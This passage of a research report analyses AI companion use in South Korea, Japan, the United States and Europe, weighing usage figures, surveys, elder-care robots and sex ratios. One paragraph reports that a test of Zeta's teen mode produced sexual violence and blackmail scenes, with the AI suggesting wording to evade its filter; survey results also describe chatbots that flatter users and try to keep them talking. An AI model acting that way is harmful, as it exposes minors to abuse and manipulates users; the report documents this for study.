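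On both Zeta and Crack, people in their twenties spend more time than teenagers do. Public debate in Korea is mostly about teenagers, and both companies have promised to limit them to three hours a day by early 2027. A teenager who spends 47 hours a month on Zeta averages about an hour and a half a day, half the limit. The cap will therefore affect teenagers only on days when their use is well above average, and it won't affect people in their twenties.

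Older reports give much longer daily times. The Star cites Mobile Index data from June 2025 showing an average of two hours and 46 minutes a day, or 83 hours a month if people used Zeta every day. The daily average probably covers only days when someone opened the app. A teenager averaging that much would reach 47 hours after 17 days of use.

Estimates of the number of Zeta users still differ, and newer figures have widened the gap. *외로움 달래는 AI에 지갑 열었다…'감성 AI' 돌풍* (이, 2026), an article for the news agency Newsis, reports 4.02 million users in Korea in February 2026, nearly four times the figure Moon gave about a month earlier. It also reports 6 million sign-ups worldwide by March. Both figures can be right only if two-thirds of everyone who had ever registered, in any country, were Koreans active in a single month, or if many people use the app without registering. In June 2025, by the company's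 own count, only a little over a third of registered users were active. If that ratio still held in early 2026, Zeta had a little over 2 million monthly users worldwide.

This affects the claim that Koreans spend more than twice as long on Zeta as on ChatGPT. The Newsis article gives 113.4 million hours for Zeta in February and 50.5 million for ChatGPT. 최 and 장 (2026) report in *'관계형 AI'에 빠져든 1020… 과몰입·유해 대화 노출 주의보* that the lawmaker Kim Woo-young presented a similar total for Zeta, about 110 million hours a month, at a parliamentary audit in October. That would be more than the combined total for the ten leading general assistants, which ZDNet Korea put at 4.6 billion minutes, or 77 million hours, in September. But Zeta's February figures work out at 28 hours per user. If Zeta had 1.1 million Korean users, as Moon reports, the total at that rate would be about 31 million hours, well below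 ChatGPT's.

Time per user is high in every source and doesn't depend on this dispute. WiseApp's figures put it at 22 hours for October 2025 and 28 for February, and 이데일리's *한 달 40시간 푹 빠졌다”… 챗GPT 누르고 네이버웹툰 턱밑까지 온 ‘제타’* (2026) reports 40 for July. Some of the rise may come from comparing figures from different trackers.

There is less data on users' sex than on their age. In October 2024 Scatter Lab reported that 65 percent of Zeta's users were female. The Star repeated that share in 2025, along with the same 87 percent for users in their teens and twenties, so both figures are probably old. The Mobile Index figures that Financial News published for August 2026 are broken down only by age. The 65 percent therefore describes Zeta's first million sign-ups, and the app has had at least five million since. Jung suspects that women prefer entertainment based on text and stories, and said that they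 tend to write longer messages. If they do, women account for a larger share of the conversation than of the users.

The Star also suggests that as many as one in four older teenagers could be using Zeta. This figure compares the company's 900,000 monthly users with the 3.6 million Koreans aged 12 to 19, which treats every user as a teenager. Scatter Lab declined to give the actual share of teenagers. The figure for Crack is firmer, with teenage users equal to about 7 percent of that age group, and some of them presumably use Zeta too.

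### Whether interactive fiction is companionship

Companies describe these apps as entertainment. Wrtn's chief product officer, Dong-jae Lee, compares Crack's AI to a dungeon master, the person who runs a tabletop role-playing game and makes up the plot in response to the players (Gordon, 2026, *Korean startup Wrtn is on track to pass $100M*). Zeta has moved further toward entertainment. ZDNet Korea reports that in September 2026 it added a visual novel mode, named after a type of illustrated story game, in which the characters' expressions and the backgrounds change with the conversation. Naver Webtoon, a large publisher of online comics, has planned a similar service with its own characters.

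Some users also describe the apps this way. A 27-year-old woman told Newsis that she liked Zeta's well-built fictional worlds. A 30-year-old said she had meant to try it briefly but spent an hour and a half on it, partly because the plot kept moving even when she put little effort into her replies. Neither mentioned feeling close to a character.

But much of the fiction is about intimacy with the user. The App Store page for *zeta* advertises "contract love affairs with a CEO" and obsessive love triangles. The Star describes one character, Kwon Seo-hyuk, a tortured romantic lead who, when told that the AI will be reset, replies that "even if I'm erased, the memory of loving you will remain". A reader of tragic romance would expect such a line, but someone who has talked to him every night for months may take it differently.

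Lee Chang-ho, a researcher at South Korea's National Youth Policy Institute, told The Korea Herald that teenagers use Zeta as a companion, not as a tool. He contrasted this with his team's survey of nearly 6,000 students, most of whom used generative AI for about half an hour a day, mainly for homework. But the survey can't show how teenagers use Zeta, because it took place in early 2024 and Zeta came out only in April of that year. Lee's distinction between tool and companion also leaves out the possibility that teenagers use Zeta like a novel or a game.

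Better evidence would show whether people keep returning to the same character and whether they talk about their own lives. Scatter Lab could answer the first question from its records, and Jung has partly answered it by reporting that some devoted users spent more than 1,000 hours with a single character over eight months, or about four hours a day. That is long enough to count as an ongoing relationship, whatever the company calls the product. But these users are extreme cases, and someone who starts a new adventure every week could spend as many hours on the app. The number of Zeta users is therefore best treated as an upper limit on the number who have a companion there.

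In September 2024 the most popular character on Zeta was Su-hyeon, a school bully who insults and humiliates the user. Users sent her about 90 million of the 970 million messages they wrote that month, or 9 percent. A rule that a companion must not demean its user would be sensible for an AI that people confide in, but it would also ban fictional characters like Su-hyeon.

A duty to disclose that the character is an AI is easier to reconcile with fiction. According to ZDNet Korea, Zeta displays this disclosure throughout the conversation, so the character can stay in role. Playing along with a story is more dangerous when the user is a minor. 최 and 장 report that a lawmaker's office tested the teen mode and, after repeated attempts to evade the filter, got scenes of sexual violence and blackmail. In some cases the AI itself suggested wording that would get past the filter.

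### Confiding in chatbots outside the character apps

Character chat is only part of companion use in Korea. In March 2026 the children's charity ChildFund Korea surveyed 3,300 people aged 14 and over, described as children and adolescents from across the country. About 33 percent had confided in a generative AI chatbot when they were struggling or depressed, according to ZDNet Korea's article on Crack's teenage users. The article doesn't explain how the charity recruited respondents, so the result may not hold for all Korean teenagers.

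The question asked whether respondents had ever done this with any chatbot, so it counts people who did so only once with ChatGPT. Still, a third is several times Crack's share of teenagers, and many of these conversations probably take place on general assistants. The Star's *AI chats feel ‘emotionally meaningful’* reports a separate survey by the research firm Embrain, in which 38 percent of teenagers and 42 percent of people in their twenties said that they could have meaningful emotional exchanges with generative AI. The similarity between the two surveys' results is partly coincidental, since the first asked what people had done and the second what they thought possible.

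ChildFund Korea also asked which protections young people wanted most. Limits on entering personal information came first, at 39.7 percent, followed by blocking dangerous questions and answers, at 28.9 percent. Only 6.2 percent chose time limits. Teenagers have an obvious reason to dislike time limits, but the content of a conversation can also matter more to their safety than its length.

None of this shows how many young Koreans depend emotionally on a chatbot. The National Assembly Research Service, which advises South Korea's parliament, warned in July 2026 that children are more prone than adults to emotional dependence that leads to distorted thinking and social isolation, according to Financial News' *Good job, I'm on your side* (2026). To test that, researchers would have to follow the same young people over time.

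### Japan from Rinna to Zeta

In 2015 Microsoft launched Rinna, a Japanese counterpart to Xiaoice. It had the persona of a high-school girl and ran on LINE, the messaging app that most people in Japan used. Several million people added it as a contact, but as with Xiaoice, that figure doesn't show how many kept talking to it.

By then, Japanese companies had been selling scripted romance for two decades. *Tokimeki Memorial*, in which the player courts girls at a high school, and *Angelique*, an early romance game for women, both came out in 1994. *LovePlus*, which Konami released for a handheld console in 2009, was closer to an AI companion. Romance games usually end when the couple get together, but the main part of *LovePlus* starts at that point. The girlfriend follows the console's clock, so a player who arranges a date for Sunday afternoon has to turn up then. The relationship can go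 on indefinitely. Men and women had separate games, so we can't infer from the genre's history which sex would take more readily to AI companions.

In 2016, the Tokyo company Gatebox began offering a virtual partner for the home, a small animated character projected inside a glass cylinder. The original character, Azuma Hikari, sends her owner messages during the working day and turns on the lights before they get home. The first few hundred units cost about 300,000 yen each (then more than $2,500).

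The best-known Gatebox owner is Akihiko Kondo, who in 2018 held a wedding with Hatsune Miku, a virtual singer he could talk to through the device. In 2020 Gatebox ended the software that ran her, and he could no longer talk with her. His loss resembles that of the Chinese users whose companions disappeared in 2026, and it shows that the problem is older than large language models. His case is weak evidence of how common such attachments are in Japan, because reporters around the world covered it for being so unusual.

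Current Japanese products include Cotomo, an app for spoken conversation, and Loverse, a dating app on which every match is an AI. The clearest figures are for the Korean imports. Zeta had more than 300,000 monthly users in Japan around the end of 2025, and Scatter Lab told Moon that Zeta had succeeded there without major changes for the local market. Its Japanese revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was almost eight times what it was a year earlier, according to the Newsis article. DigitalToday reports that Japan overtook South Korea in 2026 as the country with the most Zeta downloads, with the United States second by March.

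Wrtn's Japanese app, Kyarapu, is harder to assess. Gordon reports that Wrtn has over 5 million monthly users across Korea and Japan. Mobile Index counted about 539,000 for Crack in August 2026, and WiseApp counted 380,000 in September for Wrtn's general assistant, also called Wrtn. Even if nobody used both, that would leave about 4 million for Kyarapu, more than ten times as many as Zeta had in Japan. But about three months before Gordon's article, the tracker App Ape ranked Zeta first among AI entertainment services in Japan by both monthly and daily users. Unless App Ape puts Kyarapu in another category, the 5 million must include people other than app users, such as website visitors.

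Surveys give some idea of companion use outside these apps. In June 2025 the advertising company Dentsu surveyed 1,000 people aged 12 to 69 across Japan who used conversational AI at least once a week. It found that 64.9 percent could easily share their feelings with AI, compared with 64.6 percent for a best friend and 62.7 percent for their mother. The three figures are too close to rank, so AI was roughly level with a mother on this measure, even though most people had used it for two years at most.

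However, Dentsu surveyed only regular users, and Japan had relatively few of them. According to a government white paper from the same year, 26.7 percent of people in Japan had used generative AI at least once. Even if all of them had been weekly users and had answered as Dentsu's respondents did, only about 17 percent of people would have felt able to share their feelings with AI. The real share was presumably lower, and people who felt able to confide in a chatbot did not necessarily do so. Use has grown since then, so the figure for late 2026 could be much higher.

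### Companion devices for older people

Phone apps reach mostly young people, but both countries also have companions built for older people. These companions usually play a pet, a small child or a grandchild rather than a lover or a gang boss.

Japan's best-known example is Paro, a robotic baby seal that moves and makes sounds when someone strokes or speaks to it. It doesn't talk, so it is a companion only in a broad sense, but it has been tested in an unusually good trial. In *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms*, Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017) studied 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. They randomly assigned each home to Paro, the same seal with its robotic functions switched off, or ordinary care. Residents in the first two groups had the seal for 15 minutes three times a week for ten weeks.

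The trial is valuable because the switched-off seal separates the effect of the robot from that of having something soft to hold. Residents talked to the working robot and looked at it more than they did with the switched-off one. Compared with ordinary care, the working robot also increased signs of pleasure and reduced the agitation seen in video recordings. But the three groups didn't differ on a standard questionnaire about agitation. Both versions of the seal reduced the time residents spent showing no emotion, so some of the benefit came from having the toy. Because the trial took place in Australia, it can't show whether Japanese residents would respond more strongly.

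*Effect of a human-type communication robot on cognitive function in elderly women living alone* (Tanaka, Ishii and colleagues, 2012) reports a smaller Japanese trial of a robot that looked like a three-year-old boy. The participants were 34 healthy women aged 66 to 84. Half of them, chosen at random, received a robot that talked and nodded, while the others received one that looked the same but didn't talk. After eight weeks, the women with the talking robot slept better, had lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and did better on tests of judgement and verbal memory. With about 17 women in each group and many outcomes measured, some of these differences could easily be due to chance. The robot had only simple scripted speech, so a modern language model might do better, or might be more confusing.

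In South Korea, local governments give many older people who live alone a doll called Hyodol, which looks like a small child and speaks like a grandchild. It reminds its owner to eat and take medicine, and alerts a care worker if it detects no movement for a long time. Evaluations have often compared the same people before and after they received the doll, without a control group. People who receive a doll usually also get some attention from care workers, so this design can't separate the effects of the doll from those of the attention.

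Some Korean cities have also used CareCall, a service from the internet company Naver in which an AI telephones isolated people to ask how they are. For *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Deploying Conversational AI Leveraging Large Language Models for Public Health Intervention* (2023), Jo, Epstein and colleagues observed workshops and interviewed 34 people, including users, developers and the public workers who monitored the calls. Users found the calls comforting, and the workers could monitor more people. But the AI couldn't remember earlier calls, which made it seem impersonal. Soul's users had the same complaint about their AI boyfriend, though they were two generations younger and wanted something quite different from it.

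Disclosure may also be harder with older people's devices than with character apps. An on-screen notice that the companion is artificial is enough for a twenty-year-old who has just invented the character, but it may mean nothing to a person with dementia who believes that a robot seal is alive or that a doll is a child.

### How the two countries compare

According to the company's figures, about 2 percent of South Koreans used Zeta each month around the end of 2025, compared with about 0.25 percent of people in Japan. This roughly ninefold gap existed mostly because Zeta launched first in South Korea, its home market, and was still new in Japan. The gap was already changing by then, and Japan has since passed South Korea in downloads, so the 2025 figures are weak evidence of a cultural difference.

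Zeta's Japanese users are probably young, though they could be noticeably older than its Korean users. Moon reports that over 90 percent of Zeta's 1.5 million users worldwide were in their teens and twenties. Even if all 1.1 million Korean users were that young, at least 250,000 of the 400,000 users elsewhere, or more than 60 percent, must have been too. Most of those 400,000 were in Japan.

Age ratings may soon make comparisons of users' ages between Japan and South Korea less informative. 이 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] '19금' 캐릭터챗 심의 초읽기…업계, 청소년 보호 고삐*, reports that Wrtn has already given Kyarapu an adult rating in Japan and plans to raise Crack's minimum age on iPhones from 15 to 18, to meet Apple's stricter standards. Nearly half of Crack's Korean users are teenagers. If teenagers turn out to be a much smaller share of Kyarapu's users, the cause could be the rating rather than a lack of interest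 among Japanese teenagers.

The largest gap in the comparison is data on users' sex. The Korean figure is two years old, and neither Moon nor Gordon gives one for Japan. Gatebox's first character and the most famous Gatebox owner suggest a male market in Japan, and the country's long history of romance games for women suggests a female one too, but this evidence can't replace a count of current users.

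The only evidence of how intensively Japanese users use the app is Jung's remark in 2025 that many of them spent even more time per session than Koreans did. Time per session doesn't show monthly use, and people who find a foreign app in its first year are likely to be keener than those who come later. The Newsis article adds that Zeta's average revenue per user in Japan had passed $10, but doesn't give the period covered. Japanese users are willing to pay, but finding out whether they spend anything like the 47 or 61 hours a month that young Koreans do would require tracking the same app in both countries.

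## Companion use in the United States and Europe

In the United States and Europe, most people who turn to AI for company or comfort use ChatGPT or another general assistant, so the evidence comes mainly from surveys. Their estimates of how many people confide in AI are fairly similar, but their estimates of how many have had an AI boyfriend or girlfriend vary widely.

### Replika, Character.AI and PolyBuzz

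Replika, which the San Francisco company Luka launched in 2017, gives each user a single companion. The user chooses its name and appearance, and subscribers can make it a romantic partner. In early 2023 Luka stopped Replika from having erotic conversations. Many users felt that their partner's personality had suddenly changed. After users protested, the company restored the feature for people who had signed up before the change.

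Two former Google engineers founded Character.AI, which opened to the public in 2022. Its users create characters and talk to those that other people have made, so it is closer to Zeta than to Replika. In November 2025, Character.AI barred people under 18 from open-ended chats. PolyBuzz is a similar app.

### What American users do with AI

The survey that found 27 percent of American adults to be companion users covered only internet users. In May 2026 the polling firm YouGov interviewed 4,268 of them from its online panel and kept 4,031 who matched the adult population in sex, age, race and education. People counted as companion users if they used chatbots at least a few times a year and had used AI in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes. The 1,000 people who met both conditions answered the full questionnaire, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center.

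Entertainment was one of the seven purposes, and 66 percent of the users chose it, so someone who had only asked ChatGPT for jokes could count as a user. Only 20 percent of the users (about 5 percent of all online adults) had turned to AI when lonely, and 9 percent (about 2 percent of all online adults) had used it for romantic chat.

Thirty percent of men were companion users, compared with 24 percent of women. The table shows estimates of how common each purpose is among all online men and women, calculated by multiplying these rates by the share of users who gave that purpose.

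| Purpose in the past six months | Online men | Online women |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 22% | 14% |
| Advice on personal matters | 11% | 10% |
| Discussing feelings | 8% | 9% |
| Company when lonely | 7% | 4% |
| Roleplay | 6% | 3% |
| Romantic chat | 3% | 1% |

Men and women confide in AI about equally. The male lead comes from entertainment, roleplay, romance and company when lonely.

A separate survey from February 2026 supports these estimates. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) found that 10 percent of US adults had used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4 percent for companionship.

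Age made less difference in the Elon survey of Americans than it does on the Korean character apps, where most users are under thirty. Companion users made up 36 percent of people aged 18 to 29, 38 percent of those aged 30 to 49, 17 percent of those aged 50 to 64, and 14 percent of older people. Most of these companion users were using general assistants, which middle-aged people already have for work.

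How close users say they feel to their AI depends on how the question is worded. When the survey offered three descriptions of the relationship, 45 percent chose "just a tool", 38 percent chose a tool with which they sometimes had friendly conversations, and 17 percent chose something like a friend or confidante. When asked directly whether they considered AI a friend, 31 percent said yes and another 15 percent said it was more complicated than that.

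The Imagining the Digital Future Center found that 59 percent of users would rather talk to friends and family and only 11 percent to AI, while most of the others valued both equally. But 39 percent had told AI things they would not tell anyone else, and 24 percent would miss it a lot if they could no longer discuss personal matters with it. Users also noticed some habits that persona norms might address. More than a third said their chatbot sometimes agreed with them too much, and 27 percent said it seemed to want to keep them talking. Only 6 percent said it discouraged them from talking to other people.

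### Emotional support in seven Western countries

*From Chatbots to Confidants* offers the best comparison between the United States and Europe. It surveyed 4,641 people in November 2025 about whether they had used AI chatbots for emotional support, such as help managing stress, working through emotions or reflecting on their lives. The table shows the results and the share of each sample aged 25 to 34.

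| Country | Users | Respondents | Share who were users | Aged 25 to 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 184 | 312 | 59% | 45% |
| Spain | 200 | 408 | 49% | 18% |
| United States | 184 | 585 | 31% | 13% |
| Italy | 198 | 678 | 29% | 13% |
| Germany | 192 | 782 | 25% | 9% |
| Netherlands | 195 | 936 | 21% | 9% |
| France | 190 | 940 | 20% | 12% |

The survey's quota of 200 people per country seems to have applied to users, since every country has nearly 200 users but the number of respondents varies widely. Recruitment apparently continued until there were enough users, so the results don't show that most British people confide in chatbots.

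Stopping at a fixed number of users could have skewed the sample unless respondents arrived in random order. They came from a commercial online panel, and the study describes quotas for country and gender but not for age. If younger members of the British panel answered first, the survey would have reached its target and closed before many older people took part. Something like this may have happened, because 45 percent of the British sample was aged 25 to 34, and 84 percent of that group were users.

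Age accounts for more than half of the gap between Britain and France. If the British sample had the French sample's age profile, and each British age group kept its own rate of use, about 38 percent would be users rather than the actual 59 percent. That is still almost twice the French rate, but some British age groups were tiny, and panel members in the two countries may differ in other ways.

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on another recent survey that gives reason to doubt that Britain is far ahead. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. In the United States, Canada and Britain, 20 percent used AI daily, the lowest level in the survey, compared with about 35 percent in Italy and Japan. Daily use is not the same as emotional support, but young people in Britain are unlikely to lead in confiding in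 AI when half of them hardly use it.

In the seven-country study, users were younger and reported higher social standing than non-users. People aged 25 to 44 made up 58 percent of users and 21 percent of non-users. On a ten-step social ladder, 32 percent of users placed themselves on one of the top three steps, twice the share of non-users.

Users were also more likely than non-users to be married or living with a partner (64 percent compared with 57 percent). The gap was wider in the United States, at 79 percent of users and 45 percent of non-users in the study's table. Part of this gap is due to age, as nearly half of the American non-users were 65 or older and many were widowed. The study's text describes the United States as an exception where non-users are more likely to be married, but the two groups were probably swapped, since the same error appears in the text on Americans aged 35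 to 44.

The researchers found no overall difference between the sexes, but in the American sample 45 percent of men (92 of 204) and 24 percent of women (92 of 377) used AI for emotional support. The equal number of male and female users is what a gender quota would produce. The gap in percentages is much wider than in the Elon survey, where men and women were about equally likely to discuss their feelings with AI.

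The meaning of "emotional support" was also rather loose. The most common purpose was managing stress and anxiety (49 percent of users), while 18 percent sought companionship to combat loneliness. The researchers invited users to share their most recent request for support, and 731 did. Only 267 of these messages concerned mental well-being or relationships, while 158 were about productivity or general knowledge, 93 were about physical health, and the rest were mostly filler or refusals.

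### How much depends on the country

Users also rated how much chatbots benefited them, how far they trusted them with private matters, and how inclined they were to use them. Average ratings were highest in Britain and the United States and lowest in the Netherlands. Like Yankouskaya and colleagues, the researchers used a mixed model, which gives each country its own baseline. In outline, the model is:

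log-odds of a rating above k = b·x + u − t_k

Here x describes a person's age, gender, education, religion, marital status and social standing, and b contains the effect of each. The term u is a shift shared by everyone in the same country, and t_k is the threshold for giving a rating above k on the five-point scale. If Dutch users were less trusting only because fewer of them were rich or religious, b·x would account for the difference and the Dutch u would be close to zero.

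The researchers then calculated how much of the remaining variation lay between countries:

country's share = variance of u / (variance of u + 3.29)

The figure 3.29, or π²/3, is the variance assumed in this type of model for unexplained differences between individuals. For trust, the variance of u was 0.214, which gives a share of 6.1 percent. The share was 5.0 percent for inclination to use chatbots and 4.2 percent for perceived benefits.

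These small shares don't support the study's conclusion that demographics are the main source of variation, because the calculation leaves out the variation that demographics explain. After the model accounts for demographics, about 95 percent of the remaining variation is between people in the same country. This could come from differences in their personalities, their experiences with chatbots or the way they use a rating scale.

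Two countries can differ widely even when country accounts for only a small share of the variation. On trust, the British u was 0.81 and the Dutch u was −0.54, so a British user had nearly four times the odds of giving a higher rating than a Dutch user with the same demographics. That difference is slightly larger than the largest demographic effect in the model, which was between people on the top step of the social ladder and those on the seventh. Still, people within each country differ so much that a persona norm designed for the average Dutch user would suit many Dutch users badly.

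The model covers only people who already used AI for emotional support, so it can't explain why some countries have more users. It also can't show that culture causes the differences in ratings, because chatbots may work better in English, and people in some countries are more inclined to agree with survey statements.

### Romantic and sexual use

Brian Willoughby of Brigham Young University and colleagues asked 2,969 American adults whether they had ever chatted with an AI system meant to simulate a romantic partner. The Institute for Family Studies' *Counterfeit Connections* gives the results by sex and age.

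| Group | Had chatted with a simulated romantic partner | Used one for sexual purposes |
|---|---|---|
| Men aged 18 to 30 | 31% | 14% |
| Women aged 18 to 30 | 23% | 7% |
| Older men | 15% | 5% |
| Older women | 10% | 3% |

The headline figure of 19 percent of US adults having done this is probably too high, because the researchers deliberately recruited extra young adults. The four rates in the table average 19 percent only if people aged 30 or under made up nearly half of the sample, but they are about a fifth of the adult population. With the same age mix as the adult population, the figure would be closer to 15 percent.

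Even 15 percent is about six times the Elon survey's estimate for romantic chat, partly because Willoughby's survey counted anyone who had ever tried it, while the Elon survey covered only the past six months. *Romantic AI use is surprisingly common and linked to poorer mental health* (Dolan, 2025) reports that those who did chat with romantic bots averaged about 50 minutes a week. That is less than four hours a month, far less than Zeta's users spend on their stories.

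A follow-up, *Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026), measured more regular use, but only among 2,431 people aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married. Fifteen percent often chatted with a romantic AI companion, including more than one in six men and more than one in ten women. The rate was over 17 percent among married people, higher than among those who were dating. Dolan reports that the earlier survey found more use among people in committed relationships than among single people. Romantic AI is therefore not only a substitute for people who have no partner.

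The follow-up's rates may be unreliable. "Often" was the top of a four-point scale, and respondents decided for themselves what it meant. The sample was also unusual, in that about 15 percent of participants described themselves as completely or mostly homosexual, several times the share that national polls usually find. This could mean that the panel attracted an unrepresentative group or that some respondents clicked through without reading, despite the researchers' checks. Even a few careless answers can greatly inflate the measured rate of a rare behaviour. Willoughby and colleagues themselves cite a Gallup survey in which 10 percent of people aged 18 to 28 had used a chatbot as a girlfriend or boyfriend in the past month.

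The surveys agree more on the split between men and women than on how many people use AI companions overall. In both of Willoughby's surveys and in Elon's, more men than women have romantic chats with AI, but many women do too. Among adults aged 18 to 30 in the first Willoughby survey, there were about three female users for every four male users.

Online communities give the opposite impression. Psychiatric Times (2026) reports that women make up roughly 89 percent of the members of forums such as r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, where people discuss their AI partners. Women may be more willing to talk about these relationships, or more likely to have lasting ones. A researcher who recruited only from such forums would overestimate the share of women among people with AI partners. The evidence for a mostly female audience in China isn't representative either, so the contrast with the United States may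 be smaller than it looks.

### Teenagers and young adults

Common Sense Media found that 72 percent of American teenagers had tried an AI companion by 2025, but only about a third had used one for social interaction and relationships, including roleplay, romance and emotional support. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) covered chatbots in general and reported lower figures for social uses. In autumn 2025, 16 percent of those aged 13 to 17 had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12 percent for emotional support or advice, while more than half had used them for schoolwork.

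About a third of young South Koreans in the ChildFund survey had confided in a chatbot, nearly three times the share of young Americans in Pew's survey who had used one for emotional support. The true difference may be smaller, because the Korean survey took place about half a year later and included no one under 14. Still, the gap is one of the few signs that young Koreans may confide in AI more than young Americans do.

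Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that more than a third of American 9-year-olds had used an AI chatbot or companion, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. The nationally representative survey covered 1,211 people aged 9 to 17.

*Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that four in five teenagers use chatbots for schoolwork and emotional support. Four in five is probably the share who use chatbots for any purpose, not the share who seek emotional support. If nearly half of children aged 9 to 12 and four in five teenagers used chatbots at all, the average would be about 65 percent, which matches the headline of NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026).

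Young adults may confide in AI more than teenagers do. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports a much higher rate than the 12 percent for teenagers, although the adult survey took place more than four months later.

There is much less data on European teenagers. The Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens in the U.S., Brazil, and France Use AI Chatbots* covers nearly 2,850 people aged 13 to 17 and reports that boys and daily users use AI in more personal and emotional ways. Across all 16 countries, 33 percent of Gallup's older age group had used AI as a companion. Gault reports that almost half of the Australians who had done so rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12 percent of the Poles. As with the trust ratings in the seven-country study, some of that gap may reflect how people in each country use rating scales.

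### Companion apps and general assistants

Dedicated apps account for only a small share of American companion use. In the Elon survey, 83 percent of companion users had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8 percent had used Character.AI. Only 1 percent, or about ten people, used Character.AI more than any other chatbot. The survey didn't list Replika, but at most 2 percent of users had used any chatbot outside the list. ChatGPT was also the most common platform among the partnered young adults whom Willoughby and colleagues surveyed about romantic AI, so even romantic use often happens on a general assistant.

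Character.AI's users tend to be younger than ChatGPT's. Among companion users, 10 percent of those under 45 had used Character.AI, compared with 3 percent of those aged 45 and over. For ChatGPT, the figures were 89 and 70 percent. Surveys of adults understate the age difference because they leave out the teenagers who also used Character.AI.

People also use AI for different things depending on their income. According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 44 percent of companion users earning at least $100,000 a year had asked for advice on personal matters, compared with 33 percent of those earning under $50,000. The lower-income group was more likely to have sought company when lonely, at 24 percent compared with 15 percent of the higher-income group. The high social standing of users in the seven-country study may therefore be typical of people who want help with stress or a decision,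 but not of those who want company.

Most people who confide in a general assistant accept the persona that comes with it, whereas choosing or shaping a persona is the point of Character.AI and Replika. In the Elon survey, 55 percent of users had not customised their chatbot at all, and only 19 percent had named it. A company that changes a general assistant's default manner can therefore alter many people's confidant at once.

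Relationships on general assistants can be just as intense. For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people, some of them outside the United States, who had begun a romance with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25. Six used an assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek, and ten used companion or character apps. Participants said the relationship had comforted them and taught them social skills, but also that it felt like a drug they could not quit and made them less interested in dating people.

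Five of the six relationships on general assistants had lasted at least six months, compared with four of the ten on dedicated apps. The difference could easily be due to chance in such a small group of volunteers, whom the researchers found mainly through online communities. Still, these figures don't suggest that romances with general assistants are only passing experiments.

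## Sex ratios and the surplus of men

Young men outnumber young women in China and South Korea because for years many parents used ultrasound scans and abortion to make sure they had a son. Japan and the United States have no such history. Some Chinese and Korean men will therefore never find a wife in their own country, and an AI girlfriend is an obvious thing for them to try. If the surplus of men explains national differences in companion use, use should be higher in countries with a surplus, and most users should be men.

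### Three different ratios

Where parents don't select their children's sex, about 105 boys are born for every 100 girls. Herald Business gives the usual range as 105 to 107 and explains that males die at higher rates at every age, so the sexes are roughly equal in number by the time they marry. The ratio for the whole population is usually lower still, because women live longer. Someone looking for a partner faces the ratio among unmarried people of marrying age, which depends on both births and who has already married.

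| | At birth, at its peak | At birth, 2020 or 2021 | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | about 124 (2007) | 111.3 | 104.2 (2025) |
| South Korea | about 116 (1990) | 104.9 | about 100 (2020) |
| Japan | no lasting rise | about 105 | about 95 (2020) |
| United States | no lasting rise | 105 | about 96 (2020) |

The 2025 figure for China, from the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Communiqué of the 1% National Population Sample Survey in 2025* (2026), is close to normal because it averages a surplus of young men with a surplus of old women. The ratio at birth shows the surplus of males more clearly. It was still 111.3 boys per 100 girls in 2020, after falling by 6.8 in ten years, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Main Data of the Seventh National Population Census*.

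*The Competitive Saving Motive* (Wei and Zhang, 2011) reports that China's sex ratio at birth was a normal 106 boys per 100 girls in 1980. The ratio climbed from the mid-1980s and passed 120 by 2005. Parents wanted sons, the state limited how many children they could have, and ultrasound let them learn a fetus's sex cheaply. Some girls might have gone unrecorded, since parents who hoped to try again for a son had a reason to hide a daughter. Wei and Zhang therefore compared newborns in the 1990 census with ten-year-olds in the 2000 census, when girls that age had to be registered for school. The ratio was 112 in both, so hidden daughters can't explain much of the imbalance.

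*Sex-Ratio-at-Birth Imbalances and the Sex Ratio at Marriage in Korea* (Cho, 2024) reports that South Korea's sex ratio at birth stayed above the natural range from the early 1980s until 2007. Parents intervened most when they had few chances left to have a son. Among third and later children born in 1990, there were 193.7 boys for every 100 girls. The overall ratio was down to 104.9 by 2020, according to *'Preference for Sons' is a Thing of the Past* (Song), but the men born in the skewed years are now between about 19 and 46.

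Ratios among single people are much higher, but a large surplus of single men does not prove a shortage of women. In 2020 there were 119.5 unmarried men per 100 unmarried women among Koreans born in 1995, 144.6 among those born in 1990, and 229.8 among those born in 1970. The 1970 group has the highest ratio even though it was born before most of the sex selection. Cho's figures imply that it had only about 101 men per 100 women overall, but 16.4 percent of the men had never married, compared with 7.2 percent of the women. Japan has a similar gap without any sex selection. In its 2020 census, about half of men aged 30 to 34 had never married, compared with a little over a third of women.

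### How many men are left over

Wei and Zhang put the ratio among Chinese people approaching marriage at about 115 men per 100 women in 2007. At that ratio, if every woman marries a man from this group, 15 of the 115 men, or 13 percent, stay single. The estimate may have been high for 2007, since Edlund, Li and colleagues give a ratio of only 106 for people aged 16 to 25 in 2004 in *Sex Ratios and Crime*. A ratio of 115 is reasonable now, because people in their early twenties were born when the ratio at birth was close to 120.

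Men also tend to marry younger women. When births are falling, each year's men then have to look for wives among a smaller year of women:

share of men unmatched = 1 − (1 − g)^d / r

Here r is the number of men per woman born in the same year, g is the yearly fall in births, and d is the age gap between spouses in years. The last column below assumes that men marry women two years younger and that births fall by 3 percent a year.

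| Men per 100 women | Unmatched, same-age couples | Unmatched, with age gap and falling births |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 6% |
| 105 | 5% | 10% |
| 115 | 13% | 18% |

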